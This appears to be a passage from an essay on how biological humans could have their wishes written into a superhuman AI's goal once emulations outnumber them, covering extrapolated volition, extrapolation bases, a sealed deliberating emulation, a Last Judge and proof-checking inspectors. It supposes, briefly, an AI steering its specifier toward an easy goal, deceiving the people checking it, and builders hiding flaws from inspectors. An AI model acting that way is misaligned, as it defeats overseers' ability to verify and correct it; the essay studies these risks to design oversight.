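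Negotiating with people who don't exist yet is also awkward, but the people who expect to upload and the companies that will own the hardware could sign an agreement. Many others won't know whether they will upload, which gives them a reason to want terms that are fair to both sides. Fairness would also help the agreement last. If biological humans used their early advantage to give each emulation an 80-millionth of a vote, they should expect 80 billion minds to try to escape the agreement.

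Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value people give up under a limit, the greater their incentive to evade it, and countries that accept it may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

A stopgap might be enough for biological humans facing emulations if it lasted until the superhuman AI was ready. At five times human speed, the 20-year project would take four calendar years, so a human chamber would have to keep its veto for about one parliamentary term. Neither the chamber nor the emulations could enforce much against the finished AI, so the veto would be most valuable for influencing the goals the AI is designed to have.

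## Writing biological humans into the AI's goal

Biological humans could use a short-lived veto to settle whose wishes the finished AI will carry out, and that decision would outlast the veto. If the builders include biological humans' wishes in its goal, the AI will look after them even when they have too few votes to matter and no court can punish it.

### What people would want if they knew more

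*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces its proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky's AI would instead work out what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. It would do the same for all of humanity, and act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

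Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose our distant, much wiser selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should visibly and safely shut down.

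He wanted to stop a small group of builders from deciding humanity's future. He calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superhuman AI and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He wouldn't want them to write their religion into it, and they wouldn't want an atheist like him to write in his opinions. The only advice each side could expect the other to take is to include everybody, so each side should take that advice itself.

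The test works well for emulations. If biological humans were about to build the AI, emulations would tell them to count emulations' wishes too, so emulations who build it should count biological humans' wishes. But the test would persuade only builders who fear they might be mistaken, so it would not persuade the copy of Victor, who wants to be rich, safe and admired.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that humanity has a hidden common goal for an AI to discover. In Yudkowsky's story, the fundamentalists and the atheist eventually agree, whereas real people have detailed moralities specific to their cultures. If that's right, the AI would find much less agreement than Yudkowsky hopes, but it might still find enough to protect biological humans. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account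 of the proposal, expects nearly everyone to agree that an AI shouldn't turn them into paperclips, even if they never agree about pizza toppings. The AI would then protect people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

### The extrapolation base and its date

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses who should be in the extrapolation base, the group whose wishes the AI would extrapolate. The candidates include digital minds, the dead, people not yet born and animals. He considers starting with only the adult humans alive when the AI's creation begins, and admitting others only if those adults' extrapolated wishes favor it. He thinks the exact boundary may not matter much, because the doubtful cases are few compared with the rest of the population.

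That is reasonable for foetuses, but it fails badly for emulations. If emulations build the AI, they already exist when its creation begins, so somebody has to decide whether an emulation is an adult human. With 8 billion biological humans and 80 billion emulations, that decision determines whether emulations make up 91% of the base or none of it.

The table compares three ways of choosing the base, with equal weight for every member and an assumed 80 billion emulations and 8 billion people before anyone uploads.

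| Extrapolation base | Who speaks for people who upload | Biological humans' share if 1,000 people upload | Their share if 4 billion people upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive just before the first emulation | The people they were before the scan | Over 99.9999% | 50% |
| Every mind that exists when the AI is built | Each emulation as it is by then | 9% | 5% |
| The same minds, but counting each lineage once | The lineage as it is by then | Over 99.9999% | 50% |

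The early base and the lineage base give the same percentages, but they could produce very different AIs. Suppose half of humanity uploads and the emulations gradually stop caring about friendship. The early base counts the values uploaders held before their scans, when nearly all of them valued friendship. Friendship could lose half its support under the lineage base, which counts the values of their descendants instead. An early date therefore protects biological humans against drift in the emulations' values as well as against copying.

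Counting lineages also requires deciding what a lineage wants when its members disagree. If the AI gives less weight to confused or contradictory wishes, a tightly disciplined superorganism will have much more influence than a lineage whose copies have come to want different things.

The early base has its own problems. Anyone born after the deadline has no weight, and depends on their parents' generation wanting good things for them. The AI also has to reconstruct what billions of people were like on a date that may be years in the past. It would have excellent records of the people who uploaded, whose scans were saved, but would know much less about people who were never scanned.

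Arbital defends a base of living humans partly on political grounds. Living people might fight over an AI that ignored them, whereas other mammals aren't sponsoring the project and the dead can't object. Powerless people, such as young children and uncontacted tribes, are included mainly because leaving them out would be a rotten thing to do. In a world run by emulations, the political argument would favour emulations, and biological humans would be in much the same position as the uncontacted tribes.

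Moret proposes the widest base in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, arguing that it should include all sentient beings and count future ones in their own right once they exist. This would be much fairer to an emulation created after the deadline. But if the base never closes, every faction will always have a reason to create more members.

### Letting an emulated person decide

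The instruction to extrapolate a population's wishes is vague. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Christiano tried to make a similar instruction precise. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano proposed specifying an emulation of a particular person, placing it in an imaginary environment with enormous resources and plenty of time to think, and defining the AI's goal as whatever the emulation finally decides.

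The AI would have to reason about what the emulation would decide without needing to run it, much as a chess player can tell that a position is lost without playing it out. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its main appeal is that people facing an emergency could leave the philosophical questions to someone with more time.

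Suppose the designers choose a teacher called Nora. In her sealed world she pays no rent, no rival lineage can outbid her, and nobody is racing her to finish, so several causes of drift disappear. But her software may still contain a faulty learning rule, and centuries of solitude could change anyone in strange ways. If she makes copies of herself for company, they will form a small society, where fashion and competition could also cause drift.

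Value drift during the deliberation would also do more damage than value drift among the builders. If the builders' values change, a specification they wrote earlier may still bind them, but Nora's final answer is itself the specification. If she comes to despise biological humans in her 800th year, the AI will pursue the goals of someone who despises them.

More thinking time is therefore not always better. As an invented example, suppose that after *t* years the chance that Nora has corrected her most serious mistakes is 1 − e^(−*t*/50), and the chance that nothing has corrupted her values is e^(−*t*/500). If these are independent, the chance of a good answer is

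(1 − e^(−*t*/50)) × e^(−*t*/500).

This is 32% after 20 years, peaks at about 72% after 120 years, and falls to 14% after 1,000. The designers wouldn't know the real rates, but they should worry about any plan that treats ten thousand years of reflection as obviously safer than a hundred.

The AI's builders could consult many people in separate sealed worlds and have the AI act only on conclusions most of them share. This would keep one person's peculiar obsession from guiding the AI, but it would not protect against a fault in the software that runs all of those people. The builders could also borrow a rule from Yudkowsky and let the conclusions of later centuries forbid actions but not require them.

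Critics have pointed out that if Nora can observe or model the AI that will follow her decision, the AI may have a reason to act in ways that lead her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. One remedy is to block all outside information from her world, but she might then know too little about the AI to instruct it well.

To reason about Nora, the AI might also need a model so detailed that it is a person. The AI would then be keeping her in a box for centuries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments consider banning attempts to simulate a living person without consent. Such a ban would rule out detailed models of everyone in a base of 8 billion people. Yudkowsky hoped that cruder, unconscious models would be good enough to predict what a whole population would agree on, but worried that they might be systematically biased.

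Whoever chooses Nora has enormous influence. If emulated builders pick one of themselves, the AI will serve a builder. Biological humans would do better with a thousand people chosen by lot, though only people willing to upload could be chosen.

### Full wishes, a joint base or a guaranteed minimum

The goal most generous to biological humans would be to carry out their full extrapolated wishes and nobody else's. Emulations would get only what those wishes gave them, which could be a great deal, since many people would want their uploaded parents and friends to flourish. But Bostrom warns that if an AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for digital minds. The lives of 80 billion emulations would depend on the kindness of people who may find them creepy.

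They might agree anyway if they had promised to before their scans, or if biological humans still controlled the electricity. They would be more likely to keep the agreement if they had some safeguard against a terrible result. Arbital describes a suitable one. The AI first works out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then checks whether the project's contributors would accept the result, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. They can approve or reject the result but can't change it. If they reject it, the AI removes from everyone's wishes whatever would override other people's interests if it had unchecked power, and checks again. If they reject the second result, the AI shuts down. This would let emulated builders reject an AI that enslaved them without letting them design one that enslaved biological humans.

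A joint base that includes both groups is easier for emulations to accept, and the test with the al-Qaeda programmers supports it. The danger for biological humans is that emulations could greatly outnumber them. If the AI weighs how strongly people care, 8 billion humans can still prevail over 80 billion emulations when each human cares more than ten times as much as each emulation does. This weighting would probably save the humans' farmland, since starving matters far more to a person than slightly cheaper electricity does to an emulation, but it wouldn't help them much in a disagreement about what kind of society to build.

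Even this protection is uncertain. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky leans against building the rules about strength of agreement into the AI's starting design, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo. He admits that if 80% of people were selfish, their extrapolated wishes might rewrite the AI to exclude the other 20%; biological humans make up only 9% of the joint base.

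Bargaining between members isn't safe either. In one version, if the members can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives malicious people far too much power, and Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 addition to Arbital. Suppose 1% of the base would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would give up almost anything to avoid it. If all the emulations descend in equal numbers from 1,000 people, eleven malicious founders would be enough to make up that 1%.

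Emulations could also claim that each of their minds deserves extra weight. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two grounds for such a claim. A mind might gain more than we do from the same resources, or it might be a "super-patient", whose interests would count for more because it had a higher moral status. The second idea is controversial. An ordinary emulation would not obviously fit either description, though a heavily enhanced one might.

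The simplest fix is to give each group half the weight, whatever its size. Emulations as a group would then gain nothing by making more copies. This split seems unfair because each biological human would count for as much as ten emulations, but giving every individual equal weight isn't the only defensible choice. A commenter on Arbital argues that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, each party should get enough influence to have no reason to defect. By that reasoning, the right weights depend on what each group could do if the talks failed, and biological humans should settle the weights while they can still refuse to build the computers.

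Emulations would give up the least if the AI's goal guaranteed biological humans a minimum level of resources and left everything else to emulations. Giving each of 8 billion people ten kilowatts, roughly what an average American uses now, would take 80 terawatts, or about 0.05% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Emulations could agree to that out of mild affection, or in exchange for something they wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans, while warning that some rights could make a takeover easier. A deal in which emulations get basic rights and humans get the guaranteed minimum seems plausible.

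The minimum would need to cover more than electricity. Emulations might supply all the power they had promised by covering the countryside with solar panels, leaving nowhere to grow wheat. People would also want breathable air, protection from compulsory scanning, and homes they couldn't lose to taxes. Yudkowsky's main objection to short lists of principles is that an AI may sacrifice whatever the list omits. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people safe but take away their liberty. He also says that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

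A better minimum might reserve a fixed share of land and energy, to be used according to the extrapolated wishes of biological humans. Nobody would have to write a perfect list, and emulations would still know how much they were giving up. But people who want to end suffering everywhere would have no influence over the rest of the world, however well the share was used.

### How slower humans could check the result

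Emulations could agree to any of these goals and then build something else. Who is in the base would be the easiest part to check. The builders could publish a sealed record in which each person could look up their own entry. If the builders had secretly left out 1% of humanity, checks by 300 people chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing the omission. This takes an afternoon and no technical skill, but it doesn't show that the AI will use the list.

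Biological humans could test how well the AI extrapolates people by checking its predictions against what people later think. For example, the AI could predict what a thousand volunteers will think about animal farming after studying it for a year, and the testers could then compare the prediction with the volunteers' views at the end of that year. This would be a good test of short extrapolations, but it would work poorly for long ones.

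Rivals might not wait a year for the results. Arbital recommends giving the first powerful AI limited tasks and saving coherent extrapolated volition for a later AI, because it is far too difficult for a first attempt. If the first AI could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, biological humans would have time to examine the later one.

Somebody could also review the future the AI intends to create before it starts. Yudkowsky discusses a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see that future and answer only yes or no, because a judge who could ask for changes would be ruling the world. He thinks programmers should have at most about three tries at finding an acceptable design. Emulated builders would be tempted to make more. If a bad design has a 5% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one gets through is 14% with three slightly different versions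 and 92% with fifty.

A biological judge couldn't understand the AI's code, so biological humans would probably need their own AI to inspect it. This inspector could read as fast as the emulations write, but humans would still need a reason to trust it. Its makers could test it by hiding 100 flaws in practice designs. If it found them all, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of flaws like those, but the emulations might hide flaws that are much harder to find.

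If the emulations have to supply a proof that their design meets its specification, the inspector doesn't have to be as smart as the AI it inspects, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Biological humans could write the checking program themselves. The emulations would also want protection, since an inspector could steal or sabotage the design. If the inspector ran inside one of Hanson's sealed safes, it could report only whether the proof was valid.

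A proof is only as useful as the specification, and the guaranteed minimum is easier to specify. "Never scan anyone without consent" is much simpler to define than "do what humanity would want after long reflection", though it still isn't simple. *Position* (2026) similarly argues for a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes can't override. People can check accuracy and competence against the outside world today, whereas coherent extrapolated volition requires someone to solve the whole problem of extrapolation first. The floor would also help inspectors, because an AI that only follows our extrapolated wishes might conclude that we would approve of some well-meant deception, and then deceive the people checking it.

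### Whether an early date would lock in today's mistakes

A base dated before the first emulation would bind 80 billion minds to the values of people who had never met an emulation. Critics can reasonably compare this to letting the citizens of 1800 write permanent laws for us. Many of those citizens thought slavery was normal, and Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

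Yudkowsky replies that an early date fixes whose wishes the AI starts from, but those wishes can still grow. He wants the AI to find out now which of our ordinary practices will one day horrify us. If biological humans would come to respect emulations after learning what their lives were like, an AI built from the early base would take account of that from the start. The base could also widen. Yudkowsky would begin with living humans and have the AI use their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and it could do the same for emulations.

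This is a strong reply to the fear that the AI will preserve our ignorance, but it is less convincing about people who don't want to learn. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries that moral views depend heavily on people's surroundings and the status games they play, and that many people may want to freeze their views against further reflection. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to extrapolate people in the way they want to be extrapolated, so if enough of them wanted to go on despising emulations whatever they learned, it might preserve their contempt.

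A guaranteed minimum has less room to grow, so whoever writes it should let biological humans raise it later, at least within an agreed share of resources, and forbid emulations from lowering it. But a rule that emulations can never change could also protect a mistake, such as a right to own emulations as property.

The Last Judge faces the same difficulty. Yudkowsky expects something about even a very good future to horrify us, and one of his examples is that everyone might be uploaded whether they like it or not. A biological judge who saw that would almost certainly say no. She might be saving humanity from emulations that had cheated, or she might be rejecting a good future because it shocked her, as a wedding might shock the abolitionist from 1800.
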